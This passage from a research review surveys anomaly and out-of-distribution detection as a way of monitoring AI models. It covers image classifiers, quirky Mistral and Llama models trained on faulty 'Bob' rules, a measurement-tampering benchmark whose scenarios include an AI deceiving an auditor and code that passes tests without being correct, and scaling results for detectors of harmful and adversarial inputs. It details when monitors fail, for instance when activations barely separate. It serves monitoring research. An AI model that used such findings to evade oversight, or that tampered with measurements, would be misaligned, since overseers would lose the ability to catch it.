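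### Easy outliers and hard ones

House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, so tests that use them as outliers can make a detector seem better than it is. The usual response has been to assemble a harder set of outliers. One such set, ImageNet-O, consists of images on which one network, ResNet-50, does badly. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) showed that this biases the test against ResNet-50, which did worst on ImageNet-O among 525 public ImageNet classifiers.

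To solve this, they built a separate test for each classifier. They took thousands of classes from a larger version of ImageNet, removed those that overlapped with the classifier's own 1,000, and measured the classifier's average confidence on images of each remaining class. The more confident it was, the harder that class is to detect. They then sorted the classes by difficulty into eleven levels and used separate images for the final test.

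Detection got worse for every classifier with each harder level and was close to chance at the hardest. The size of the decline is more informative than the fact that it occurred, which was inevitable because the levels are defined by the same confidence that the detector uses. One of the hardest outliers is the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, an ImageNet class. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

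Most outlier classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, so whether an anomaly is hard to detect depends heavily on the network. Anomalies that are easy to detect with a small model might not be easy with a large one, or the other way round.

Better classifiers tended to be better at detection. Across the 525 networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. Huang and Li also found that larger pretrained networks generally gave better detection, and Roady and colleagues saw no difference in detection between networks of different depths when their accuracy was similar. This is some evidence against the idea that larger models are simply harder to monitor. But Galil and colleagues found that the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, so we shouldn't expect each further gain in capability to improve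 detection by the same amount.

### The best detector changes with the network

The ranking of detectors changes between image classifiers, as it did between Mistral and Llama. Galil and colleagues replaced the softmax baseline with ODIN, a refinement that rescales the network's outputs and slightly alters each image. ODIN improved detection for most classifiers, sometimes greatly, but worsened it for others. The effect also depended on difficulty. For the best classifier in the study, a vision transformer, ODIN improved the AUROC by 0.4% at the easiest level and 9% at the hardest.

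Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a pattern behind such reversals. They used VGG-13, a convolutional network (the older standard design for images), and a vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to a language model's. They trained the networks on four small or medium-sized image datasets, using several training methods for VGG-13. They sorted the outliers into near, middle and far groups by how much they differed from the normal images, as measured by a separate model.

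On VGG-13, scores computed from the network's outputs did best on near outliers, and scores based on the geometry of the last-layer activations became the best as the outliers got further away. On the vision transformer, by contrast, scores that measure how poorly an activation can be reconstructed from the main directions of normal variation were among the best at every distance, and which scores did best changed more abruptly with distance.

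They connect the difference to "neural collapse". In a well-trained classifier, the activations of each class shrink towards their class mean, the means spread out evenly, and the last layer's weights line up with those means. VGG-13 came close to this arrangement, but the fine-tuned vision transformers did not. On a measure of mismatch between weights and class means, where lower values mean stronger collapse, VGG-13 scored 0.03 to 0.13 and the transformers 0.85 to 1.27. The association remained after they controlled for accuracy, though it doesn't prove that collapse causes the change in ranking.

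They then tried to use this to choose detectors. They trained a predictor on eight measurements of collapse from the VGG-13 networks to suggest a shortlist of scores, and applied it to another convolutional network, ResNet-18, without showing it any outliers. They measured how far the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22. Compared with always using the strongest single score, the shortlist cut this shortfall by 55% for near outliers and 80% for far ones. However, a shortlist usually has an advantage over a single score because only its best member counts. The predicted shortlists also beat random ones of the same length, but by a smaller margin than they beat the single score.

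The predictor was not useful outside this family of networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist did about as well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the measurements are useful for selecting detectors only between closely related convolutional networks. Small image classifiers differ much more from frontier language models than from the models on which the predictor failed.

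The ranking of detectors can change with training even when the architecture stays the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. None of the 21 detectors was best for every training method. This matters for language models too, because developers train models of similar design in very different ways.

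### The same detector on a standard and a robust classifier

Most of these experiments use images of unfamiliar things, which are out-of-distribution inputs. Adversarial images are closer to mechanistic anomalies. They look like ordinary photographs and the network gives them ordinary labels, but those labels depend on tiny changes of a kind that doesn't determine the label of a normal image.

In 2024, EleutherAI ran an exploratory test on two image classifiers, a standard one and one trained to be robust to adversarial changes. The Mahalanobis score on activations detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8 on the standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on the robust one.

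EleutherAI did not establish why the detector fails on the robust network, but robust training itself is a plausible explanation. It teaches a network to respond less to small changes in an image. If an adversarial change then moves the activations no further than ordinary differences between photographs do, a detector that measures distance from the trusted mean will miss it. The robust network should also be harder to attack, so this does not mean that better-trained networks are generally harder to monitor. But the anomalies that remain after such training may be the ones that barely affect the activations.

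A second kind of detector estimated how much the output depended on particular directions in the activations, instead of measuring the activations themselves. Its results varied greatly from layer to layer on the standard classifier, but on the robust classifier it did marginally better than chance, fairly consistently across layers. That result is too weak to be useful on its own, though it hints that some information about the attack remained that the Mahalanobis score did not capture.

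EleutherAI tested only two classifiers and did not check whether an attacker could design images that also evade the detector. Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training affects the detection of unfamiliar classes. Krumpl and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had average AUROCs among the lowest in their study, whereas Galil and colleagues considered adversarial training irrelevant to detecting new classes.

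### From images to language models

Image classifiers let an experimenter change one thing and hold the rest nearly constant. Huang and Li trained the same network on ten different numbers of classes, and Keenan and colleagues compared backdoors by attack type on otherwise similar networks. The class-count experiment would be hard to repeat on a language model, which has no fixed list of classes to vary.

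Both remedies, class means and the grouping method, depend on labels for which normal inputs belong together, but language models have no fixed list of classes to use as labels. One could sort a language model's trusted set into categories such as programming, translation and medical questions, and fit a separate centre to each, but real requests often mix these categories.

A classifier also gives one label per image, so each image yields one set of activations per layer and one decision. A language model produces a long reply and computes new activations for every token. The detector's builder has to decide whether to use the last token, an average, or the most unusual token, and averaging over a thousand ordinary tokens could hide a brief anomaly. Many different replies to the same request may be equally normal, while each picture in a classifier test has one correct label.

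Results from image classifiers are even less informative about models that work through a task in many steps. Suppose a detector checks each step and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, the rate implied by the usual FPR95 threshold. If the errors were independent, the detector would raise at least one false alarm on a harmless 50-step task with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The errors would probably be correlated, which could make the figure much lower, but we can't estimate by how much from tests on single images. We also can't learn from these tests whether a detector would flag a harmful plan made up of steps that each look normal, because the classifiers process each image separately.

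## Experiments on language models of up to 12 billion parameters

Mallen and colleagues gave their quirky models faulty rules that still produce the right answer some of the time, so the output alone doesn't always show which method the model used.

### Alice and Bob

One of the 12 question sets asks whether a named character thinks a certain city is in the Northern hemisphere. When the character is Alice, the model learns to answer correctly. When it is Bob, the model learns to answer yes if the city is east of the Greenwich meridian and no if it is west. For New York, Alice's answer is yes and Bob's is no, and for Sydney it is the other way round. For Tokyo, both answers are yes, but Bob's is based on longitude. The Tokyo question about Bob is a small mechanistic anomaly, because the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

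The other faulty rules are also mistakes a person could plausibly make. Bob judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by checking whether the second contains a word like "not" or "nobody". He judges whether a product review is positive by checking whether it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

Mallen and colleagues fitted the detector only to Alice's answers on the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested whether it could tell Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This makes the test more demanding because Alice's answers to hard questions are normal but differ from everything in the trusted set.

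Their detector computes a Mahalanobis distance over the outputs of truth probes, one per layer. Its average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. With ordinary logistic regression probes, it scored above 0.99 on the hemisphere questions, the reviews, the sentence pairs and four of the five arithmetic sets. It did worse on questions about capital cities (0.85), science (0.83) and authors (0.78), where the models had not learned to answer very differently for Bob. The average leaves out the questions about city populations, because all the easy ones had the same correct answer.

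Scores this high mean that the detector also flagged Bob on questions like the one about Tokyo. If half of Bob's answers agreed with Alice's and the detector scored those at random, its AUROC could not exceed 0.75. So it was detecting more than wrong answers, and may have picked up the faulty method or the name "Bob".

The detector plausibly catches wrong answers because the probe outputs for them can differ between layers. Mallen and colleagues found that probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the truth when the model answered as Bob, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A list of probe outputs with "true" in the middle layers and "false" in the last ones would be rare among Alice's easy questions, so it would be far from the trusted mean.

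Mallen and colleagues tested eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found no significant variation in AUROC between them. This is the most direct evidence in the series about size, and it is encouraging. But they give no figures for individual models, and so many scores were near 1 that any difference would have been hard to detect. Their detector also reduces each layer to a single number about truth, so it uses only a few dozen dimensions even in a large model. Model size might matter more for a detector fitted to raw activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

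The same paper also reports results for probes meant to recover the true answer while the model is answering as Bob. These probes did better on more capable base models, which suggests that larger models represent the truth more clearly, or at least in a form that is easier for probes to extract.

Varied wording caused more trouble on Mistral 7B, where Mallen and colleagues replaced the single wording of each question with a mixture of ten or more. Probes trained with labels mostly held up. Two methods that learn largely without labels had recovered 67% and 59% of the performance gap between Bob and Alice with the single wording, but recovered almost none of it with the mixture. Putting the varied text inside a standard frame that always ended by asking whether a statement was factually correct reversed most of the loss for one method and all of it for the other. Neither method is an anomaly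 detector, but this is some evidence that variety in normal inputs does more harm when there are no labels to show which differences matter.

### Sixteen names instead of one

Every prompt in the trusted set for these experiments contained the name "Alice", which is unrealistic. Suppose some direction in the activations reflects the name in the prompt. Since the name never changes, trusted inputs hardly vary along this direction, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1. If the name "Bob" shifts the activations by 2 units along it, that adds (2/0.1)² = 400 to D². With several names in the trusted set, the standard deviation might rise to 1, and the same shift would add only 4. A detector can therefore do very well on the original task by detecting only the change of name, and nothing about how the model reaches its answer.

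In a 2024 follow-up, EleutherAI gave each character a group of names. The trusted set used four Alice-like names, and the test used twelve other names from each group. A name missing from the trusted set was then no longer a sign of an anomaly, because the normal test prompts also used such names. The model could still match names to groups because it had been fine-tuned on them.

The scores fell on several datasets because part of the detectors' earlier success had come from the name. EleutherAI had expected the original probe-based detector to be largely unaffected, since a good truth probe should ignore the name, but it did significantly worse. Johnston and colleagues also report a drop for the Mahalanobis score on raw activations of Mistral 7B. On every dataset except modular addition, using more names made detection no easier, and often much harder.

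EleutherAI's best online average on the harder task was an AUROC of 0.87, using the Mahalanobis score on activations. The follow-up paper reports 0.816 for what appears to be the same combination of model, features and score. That difference of 0.055 is not much smaller than the gap between Mistral and Llama on the same score, so small differences between averages in this series deserve little weight.

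The scores also differed between datasets in a way that is not visible in the averages. The Mahalanobis score combined across layers was at least 0.988 on most datasets, but 0.568 on the sentence pairs. On the population questions, combining layers raised the score from a single-layer average of 0.635 to 1.000.

Plots of the activations show why some datasets were easy. On the population questions, the direction of greatest variation in layer 16 separated Bob's prompts from Alice's, and the second direction separated the hard questions from the trusted ones, so the anomaly and the harmless change in difficulty moved the activations in different directions. On the reviews, the plots showed no such separation between Alice's and Bob's prompts in layer 16 and only a little in layer 28.

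EleutherAI also hoped to get closer to the mechanism with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much changing a particular part of the network's activations would change the output. Bob's answers should, in theory, depend on different parts. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations, but they did much better on the sentence pairs, where one version reached 0.925.

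One reason may be that the attention heads these detectors altered were the wrong components. When EleutherAI compared matching Alice and Bob prompts directly, it found that a connection between two feed-forward blocks near the end of the network played a large role in the switch on several datasets. That search requires known examples of the anomaly, so it can't serve as a detector. But it shows that the switch was partly concentrated in one place in a 7-billion-parameter model, where the detectors could have missed it.

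### From Mistral to Llama

EleutherAI held back Llama 3.1 8B while it tried out methods on Mistral. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether results carry over, because it matches how someone would develop a detector on one model and then apply it to another.

Besides activations and attribution, Johnston and colleagues used features from an estimate of how much an intervention in the network would harm a probe's predictions ("probe shift"), and from how much the answer changed when they rephrased the question. They also tried a supervised probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. The online scores included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted examples around a new input with the density around its neighbours. The offline scores included a comparison of two Gaussians, one fitted to the trusted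 data and the other to the test data, and the quantum entropy score from work on image classifiers.

On Mistral, rephrasing was no better than chance (an average of 0.506), the misconception probe was weak (0.642), and most of the other online methods scored between 0.81 and 0.86. The best online method on Mistral, the local outlier factor applied to probe shift, fell from 0.852 to 0.737 on Llama. The best online method on Llama, the local outlier factor applied to activations, reached 0.762.

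Offline detection was better on both models but showed the same gap. Quantum entropy had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The table breaks the results down by dataset. The online columns average over several detectors, with a slightly different set for each model, and the offline columns give quantum entropy alone.

| Questions | Mistral, online | Llama, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, offline |
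|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | not given | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
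| Reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.637 | 0.386 |

On arithmetic, the detectors work well on both Mistral and Llama, with about equal results. On the other questions, results vary for Mistral and are mostly close to chance for Llama. No detector works on all datasets for both models. Testing only on arithmetic would have suggested that the method carried over perfectly.

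Model size can't explain the drop, because 7 and 8 billion parameters are nearly the same. But Llama 3.1 is the more capable model, and Johnston and colleagues wonder whether training on more text makes anomalies harder to detect. They say more experiments are needed to find out. Such a trend would go against the finding of Bai and colleagues that larger models made anomaly detection easier.

### Did Llama learn the anomaly at all?

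A more mundane explanation is that there was less to detect. EleutherAI measured how much switching the character changed each model's answers and found Llama less quirky than Mistral outside arithmetic. Llama was less confident, and it leaned more towards the correct answer when answering as Bob. Training had already continued until performance on held-out questions began to worsen, so more of the same training probably would not have helped.

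On some datasets, Llama failed to learn the quirk at all, so there was no anomaly to detect and poor results there don't count against the detectors. The paper by Johnston and colleagues is inconsistent about which datasets these were. The section on fine-tuning lists science, hemispheres and authors, whereas the section on results lists sentence pairs, science and hemispheres. EleutherAI's measure of quirkiness supports the second list. It was below zero for Llama on those three datasets, meaning that at least one character did not behave as intended. Llama probably failed on all four datasets, and the results section probably leaves out authors because that dataset isn't in the results tables.

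Johnston and colleagues also write that they excluded such cases, but Llama's average of 0.791 includes all three failed datasets in the results list. Without them, the average is 0.904. That figure is also inflated, because five of the seven remaining datasets are arithmetic.

A fairer comparison uses only the six datasets that Llama learned and that have offline scores for both models. On these, quantum entropy averages 0.996 on Mistral and 0.888 on Llama. All of the difference comes from the population questions and the reviews, where it averages 0.988 on Mistral and 0.664 on Llama. Weak learning therefore explains much of the original gap, but not all of it.

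On the reviews, the online detectors were near chance on Mistral as well as Llama, so only the offline scores show a gap between the models. The population questions give a clearer contrast, but they have a flaw. The easy questions are about large cities and the hard ones about small cities, so the correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and for none of her hard ones. The normal test inputs therefore differed from the trusted set in a way unrelated to Bob. This flaw can't fully explain the contrast, because Mistral scored 1.000 offline on the same questions, but it may have hurt detection more in a model where Bob's trace was fainter.

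EleutherAI nevertheless concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it, because Llama was less quirky but still clearly quirky. The group then gave the work a lower priority. Two datasets are enough to show that detection can fail on learned behaviour, but they don't show how often it will fail on other models or whether it fails more often on better ones.

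Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the datasets whose quirk Mistral failed to learn, and they measured low quirkiness on it, yet quantum entropy separated Alice from Bob perfectly. If the model answered almost the same way for both, the detector must have responded to something other than a change in method, perhaps to the model's internal representation of which group a name belonged to. A detector could be responding to the same thing on the other arithmetic datasets, so the perfect scores there may not show that it detects a change in method.

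The scores on questions where Alice and Bob agree don't show whether the detector is picking up mechanisms or name groups. The Mahalanobis score on Mistral was slightly better on those questions (0.828) than on questions where they disagree (0.790). A detector of mechanisms would ideally produce this result, but a detector of name groups would too.

No experiment in the series tests varied character names across a wide range of model sizes. Mallen and colleagues tested many sizes but used a single name for each character, while Johnston and colleagues varied the names but tested only two models of nearly equal size. A fairly easy way to fill this gap would be to run the harder task, with varied names, on the six sizes of Pythia, which would also keep the model family the same. The experimenters would have to check that each model had learned the quirk equally well, since doubt on this point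 made the comparison with Llama hard to interpret.

### How far apart the activations are

Whether a detector worked depended closely on how far Bob's prompts moved the activations. Johnston and colleagues measure this with a normalised class separation, computed for each layer:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

The separation S is the squared distance between the mean activations of Alice's and Bob's test prompts, divided by the trace of the covariance matrix for both groups together, which is the total variance over all dimensions. No detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. The main exception was the science questions, where detection was poor despite high separation. Over 99% of the correct answers to these questions were "true" in the trusted set, while over 99% were "false" in the test set.

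These thresholds are low. If the two groups are equally large, the distance between their means makes up S/4 of the total variance, so the difference between Alice and Bob accounts for only 2.5% of the variation in the activations at S = 0.1 and 0.25% at S = 0.01.

An idealised example shows why detection changes so much between these values. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and normal activations vary independently in each, with a variance of 1. The D² of a normal input is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If Bob's prompts shift the mean by 10 units in some direction, S is about 0.1 and D² rises by 100 on average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.93. If the shift is 3.2 units, S is about 0.01 and D² rises by only 10 on average. Ordinary variation in the other dimensions almost completely hides this rise, and the AUROC is about 0.56.

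In the second case, a supervised probe with enough labels to find the right direction could ignore the other 999 and reach an AUROC of about 0.99, because the shift along that direction is 3.2 standard deviations. A probe can therefore easily detect an anomaly that an anomaly detector barely detects from the same activations.

EleutherAI found less separation between the two characters' activations in Llama than in Mistral, which fits the detection results but doesn't explain why Llama separated them less. The same measure computed on the models' outputs explained only 9% of the variation in the separation of the activations. A model can therefore answer quite differently for two characters while its activations differ little, and the size of a change in behaviour is a poor guide to whether a detector will find it.

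A developer also cannot compute S before using a detector, because it requires activations already labelled as Alice's or Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels. The best one it reported, the total variance of the outputs, explained 21% of the variation in separation, which is too little to predict which models or tasks a detector will fail on.

### Different features, the same distinctions

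If the anomaly is faint in raw activations, it might be easier to detect in a better representation of them. EleutherAI had hoped that sparse autoencoders would provide one by splitting activations into separate features, since Bob's faulty rule might use features that Alice's answers never use.

One detector counted the dictionary features that were active on a new input but had never been active on the trusted set. If the trusted questions activated 500 features and a new question activated 60, three of them outside the 500, its score would be 3. This count had an average AUROC of 0.737 on Llama, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Johnston and colleagues compared the two detectors dataset by dataset and layer by layer and found a correlation of 0.99 between their AUROCs, so the detectors worked and failed on the same datasets and layers.

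The correlation suggests that the autoencoder preserved the distinctions the Mahalanobis score already captured without revealing new ones. The autoencoder computes its features from the same activations, so if Bob's prompts barely change those activations, its features may differ little too. Normalising flows, which learn a reversible mapping from complicated data to a simple distribution, gave a similar result, with the Mahalanobis distance on the transformed activations scoring 0.737.

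This was an imperfect test of sparse autoencoders, however. EleutherAI had trained them on the ordinary Llama model, not the quirky versions, so they could not have learned any features that fine-tuning created. They also covered only two layers. An autoencoder trained on the quirky model might have done better, but if its training data included Bob's prompts, the detector would no longer rely only on trusted data.

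Only attribution features behaved differently. The correlation between the Mahalanobis score on activations and the local outlier factor on attribution was just 0.60. In some cases where activations did no better than chance, attribution did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. On Llama's reviews, for example, a probe-shift detector reached 0.741, against 0.541 for the Mahalanobis score on activations. The two kinds of feature therefore seem to carry partly independent information, but simply combining them did not raise the average.

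### Detecting tampered measurements

Quirky models switch methods because of a name, which is an artificial trigger. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a test closer to the diamond-in-the-vault example. In one of its four datasets, each item is a short Python program that begins with a diamond object in a list called a vault. A protector and a robber then perform several actions on the vault. Three measurements at the end check the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed contents include a diamond.

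All the measurements are positive in both real and fake positives, but the diamond is still there only in a real one. In a fake positive, for example, the robber may have swapped the diamond for an equally hard rock, while other code has overwritten the functions that report the shine and the contents. The trusted set contains only simple actions that can't produce a fake positive. The untrusted set also contains more complicated actions, and the detector gets no labels showing which positives in this set are fake.

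The other datasets contain stories about an AI that must make a profit and may deceive an auditor, texts that a model modifies under certain conditions, and functions that may pass their tests without being correct. For each dataset, Roger and colleagues chose the smallest model they found able to predict the measurements well enough. The four models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters.

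The task differs from standard anomaly detection because real positives may also be far from the trusted set and should still pass. Fake positives are fairly common, so methods can learn from the untrusted data, as in offline detection. In the diamond training data, one in five untrusted programs with all-positive measurements is a fake positive.

The method nearest to anomaly detection is "dirtiness probing". Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, without labels showing which untrusted positives were fake. They hoped that fake positives would look less like trusted data than real positives did, and that the probe would therefore be more confident that they were untrusted. With the 350-million-parameter model, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.91 on the diamond programs.

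A related method did slightly better, with 0.93. It used cases in which the measurements disagreed, for instance when the vault reported a diamond's hardness but not its shine. Such disagreement suggests that somebody tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. A probe trained to detect these cases also detected many fake positives in which the tampering had fully succeeded. These cases are a useful source of indirect labels, but the method depends on failed attempts that resemble successful ones, and a careful model might leave none.

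Roger and colleagues say in one part of the paper that the diamond results almost match a probe trained on the true labels, and in another that they are not close to it. Either way, both methods clearly beat the simple baselines. The method based on disagreement did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and it also beat the baselines on the modified texts. None of the more elaborate methods beat the baselines on the functions.

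That last failure may be partly due to the model's size. The 2-billion-parameter model had trouble predicting whether a function would pass its tests, and even a probe with access to the true labels did badly at telling correct functions from incorrect ones. If a model doesn't represent whether code is correct, no detector can find this in its activations. Every method also did worse on the diamond programs with weaker Pythia models that had seen little code. For tasks like these, detection may be easier on capable models than results from small models suggest.

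The benchmark also includes a rare test of how to set a threshold without labelled anomalies. On the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues modelled the scores of the positive cases as a mixture of two Gaussians, one for fake positives and one for real ones. They set the threshold so that, according to the fitted mixture, 5% of the fake positives would be accepted as real. The actual rates were 3.8% and 3.5% for the two best methods. The procedure needs enough fake positives to form a visible group, and Roger and colleagues expect it to be harder on real data, where each kind of case may form several groups.

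## The same detector on models of different sizes and kinds

A researcher can isolate the effect of size by refitting the same detector to each of a series of models that differ in little else, then comparing the results. Mallen and colleagues did this with quirky versions of the Pythia models and found no significant variation between sizes, though most scores were too close to 1 to reveal much difference. Most other tests of this kind use inputs with unusual content, such as harmful requests or questions about a new subject, and in most of them the detector works better on larger models.

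### Early tests on text

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy and colleagues (2021) fitted the Mahalanobis score to distilled, base and large versions of BERT-type models. The larger models did better on CLINC150, a varied collection of requests to an assistant, but only slightly better on a second dataset. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, did not harm detection, so a small model can apparently keep the structure that the distance relies on. RoBERTa also did better than BERT, which Podolskiy and colleagues suspect was due to its larger and more varied training data. It was therefore unclear whether detection depended on the number of parameters or on what the models had learned.

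Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a far wider range of sizes. They wanted to reject harmful requests without training on any examples of them. Their trusted set consisted of prompts from a dataset on helpfulness, and the detector had to tell new prompts of this kind from prompts in a separate dataset on harmlessness. They recorded each prompt's activations h(x) at one layer, fitted the mean μ and covariance Σ as usual, and then subtracted one distance from another:

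score(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ) − (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

Here Σ_diag keeps the variance of each dimension and drops the covariances. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the input (9, 9) had a full D² of 3.6 and a diagonal D² of 6.4, so its new score is −2.8. The input (7, 3) had a full D² of 8 and a diagonal D² of 1.6, so its new score is 6.4. The subtraction lowers scores most for inputs whose individual numbers are unusually large or small, so the inputs that still score high are those with unusual combinations of numbers.

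The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, and detection improved with size. In the large models the middle layers worked best, and the highest AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle of the 52-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues then gave the detector ten prompts labelled as harmful. This raised the AUROC to 0.94 on the largest model and 0.86 on the smallest, which is about what the largest model had reached without the examples.

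This is still one of the widest ranges of model sizes on which any such detector has been tested, and the result is encouraging. But the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so they may have differed in subject and tone as well as harmfulness. Like other tests on unsafe text, this one concerns out-of-distribution inputs more than mechanistic anomalies.

### Later tests on open models

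Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, ran a similar test on Meta's open-weight LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. They took the activations at the last token of each input from the unmodified models. When the outliers came from a different dataset (such as trivia questions among film reviews), the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of at least 0.991 at every size, which left almost no room for improvement.

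The harder outliers came from the same field as the normal inputs. For instance, the normal inputs might include requests to transfer money, with questions about an account balance as outliers. From the smallest model to the largest, the AUROC was 0.896, 0.905, 0.895 and 0.951 on banking requests, and 0.895, 0.942, 0.926 and 0.959 on travel requests. The 30-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 13-billion one on both. Between the smallest and largest models, AUROC rose by only about 0.06, but FPR95, the share of outliers wrongly accepted, fell from 57% to 26% on banking and from 68% to 18% on travel.

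Size did not help every detector. With film reviews as the normal data, the softmax baseline fell from 0.905 on the smallest LLaMA to 0.776 on the largest. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the normal banking requests, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose to 0.958, slightly above its AUROC on the untuned 65-billion-parameter model. Compressing the model's numbers to 8 bits lowered the AUROC on film reviews from 0.991 to 0.955, whereas 16 bits made almost no difference. This matters for very large models, which developers often compress to save memory.

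Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the choice of detector matters less as models improve. They compared a Mahalanobis score with a single centre to a more elaborate detector called ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the trusted activations. The diffusion model estimates s, the direction and rate at which the density of trusted activations rises most steeply around a point z, and κ, a measure of how sharply the log-density curves there. The score depends on the ratio

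T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s = −z and κ = d. A typical point has a squared length of about d, so its T is about 1, and a point twice as far from the origin has a T of about 4. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and their typical T may differ from 1, so ReSCOPED learns the usual range from the trusted set and flags values outside it.

Both detectors improved with model size, on Qwen3 language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and on DINO image models, and the difference between them almost disappeared. In the image models, Barkley and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis scores of normal images spread out more as the models grew, which by itself would make detection harder, but the scores of outliers moved outward even further, so detection improved. This is evidence against the idea that wider normal variation must hide anomalies, although the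 largest language model tested had only 4 billion parameters.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports less optimistic results for 54 image models with nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining. Larger models and more data usually improved the scores, but even a very large DINOv2 model still had considerable error of two kinds. The first occurs when a model gives a normal image and an outlier nearly the same activations, so no detector that uses those activations can separate them. The second occurs when the activations also vary with something irrelevant, which may lead a detector to flag harmless images. Increasing model size can reduce both problems, but the results provide no evidence that it eliminates them.

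### Six language models from 1.5 to 26 billion parameters

The most recent comparison is one of the few to include language models above 10 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues gave each of their six models about 206,000 safe examples and recorded the activations at the end of the model's own reply. The unsafe inputs were requests for harmful content, toxic language, and adversarial attacks from eight algorithms. The table gives averages over these three categories. The Gaussian mixture detector fits several centres instead of one. The last column gives the share of unsafe inputs that the Mahalanobis score caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones.

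| Model | Mahalanobis (AUROC) | Gaussian mixture (AUROC) | Supervised probe (AUROC) | Caught by Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 26% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.972 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.993 | 46% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.990 | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.983 | 64% |

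Detection was much worse on the 1.5-billion-parameter model than on any other, but AUROC did not rise or fall steadily with size from 8 billion parameters upward. The best detector also changed from model to model. The Gaussian mixture's AUROC was 0.082 higher than the Mahalanobis score's on GPT-oss and 0.040 lower on Gemma.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores on the smallest model to the quality of its representations. But the supervised probe reached 0.982 on that model, so its activations did differ between safe and unsafe inputs. Ordinary variation in other directions probably hid this difference from the anomaly detectors. Also, only one model has fewer than 8 billion parameters, and it is an older one, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of newer training.

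The benefit of one step in Chen and colleagues' detector did seem to depend on model size. The detector converts activations into sparse autoencoder features, groups the safe examples into clusters, and measures the distance from a new input to the nearest cluster centre. It counts only the features that are most often active on safe data. This restriction changed the AUROC by at most 0.014 on the four models of up to 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma. Someone who developed the detector on small models would have seen no reason to include the step. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models pack more concepts into the same activations, but two models from different developers are weak evidence of a trend.

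The same detector did far worse when the normal test inputs included two harmless kinds of text that were absent from the trusted set. Its AUROC fell to 0.265 on the smallest model, to between 0.386 and 0.712 on the three 8-billion-parameter models, to 0.750 on GPT-oss and to 0.454 on Gemma. On half of the models, it scored unsafe inputs as *less* unusual than normal ones more often than not. Larger models did not reliably avoid the drop, but labels corrected it, as in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the scores within each cluster using 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new harmless ones, the AUROC was at least 0.962 on every model.

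### Size and failure type in guard models

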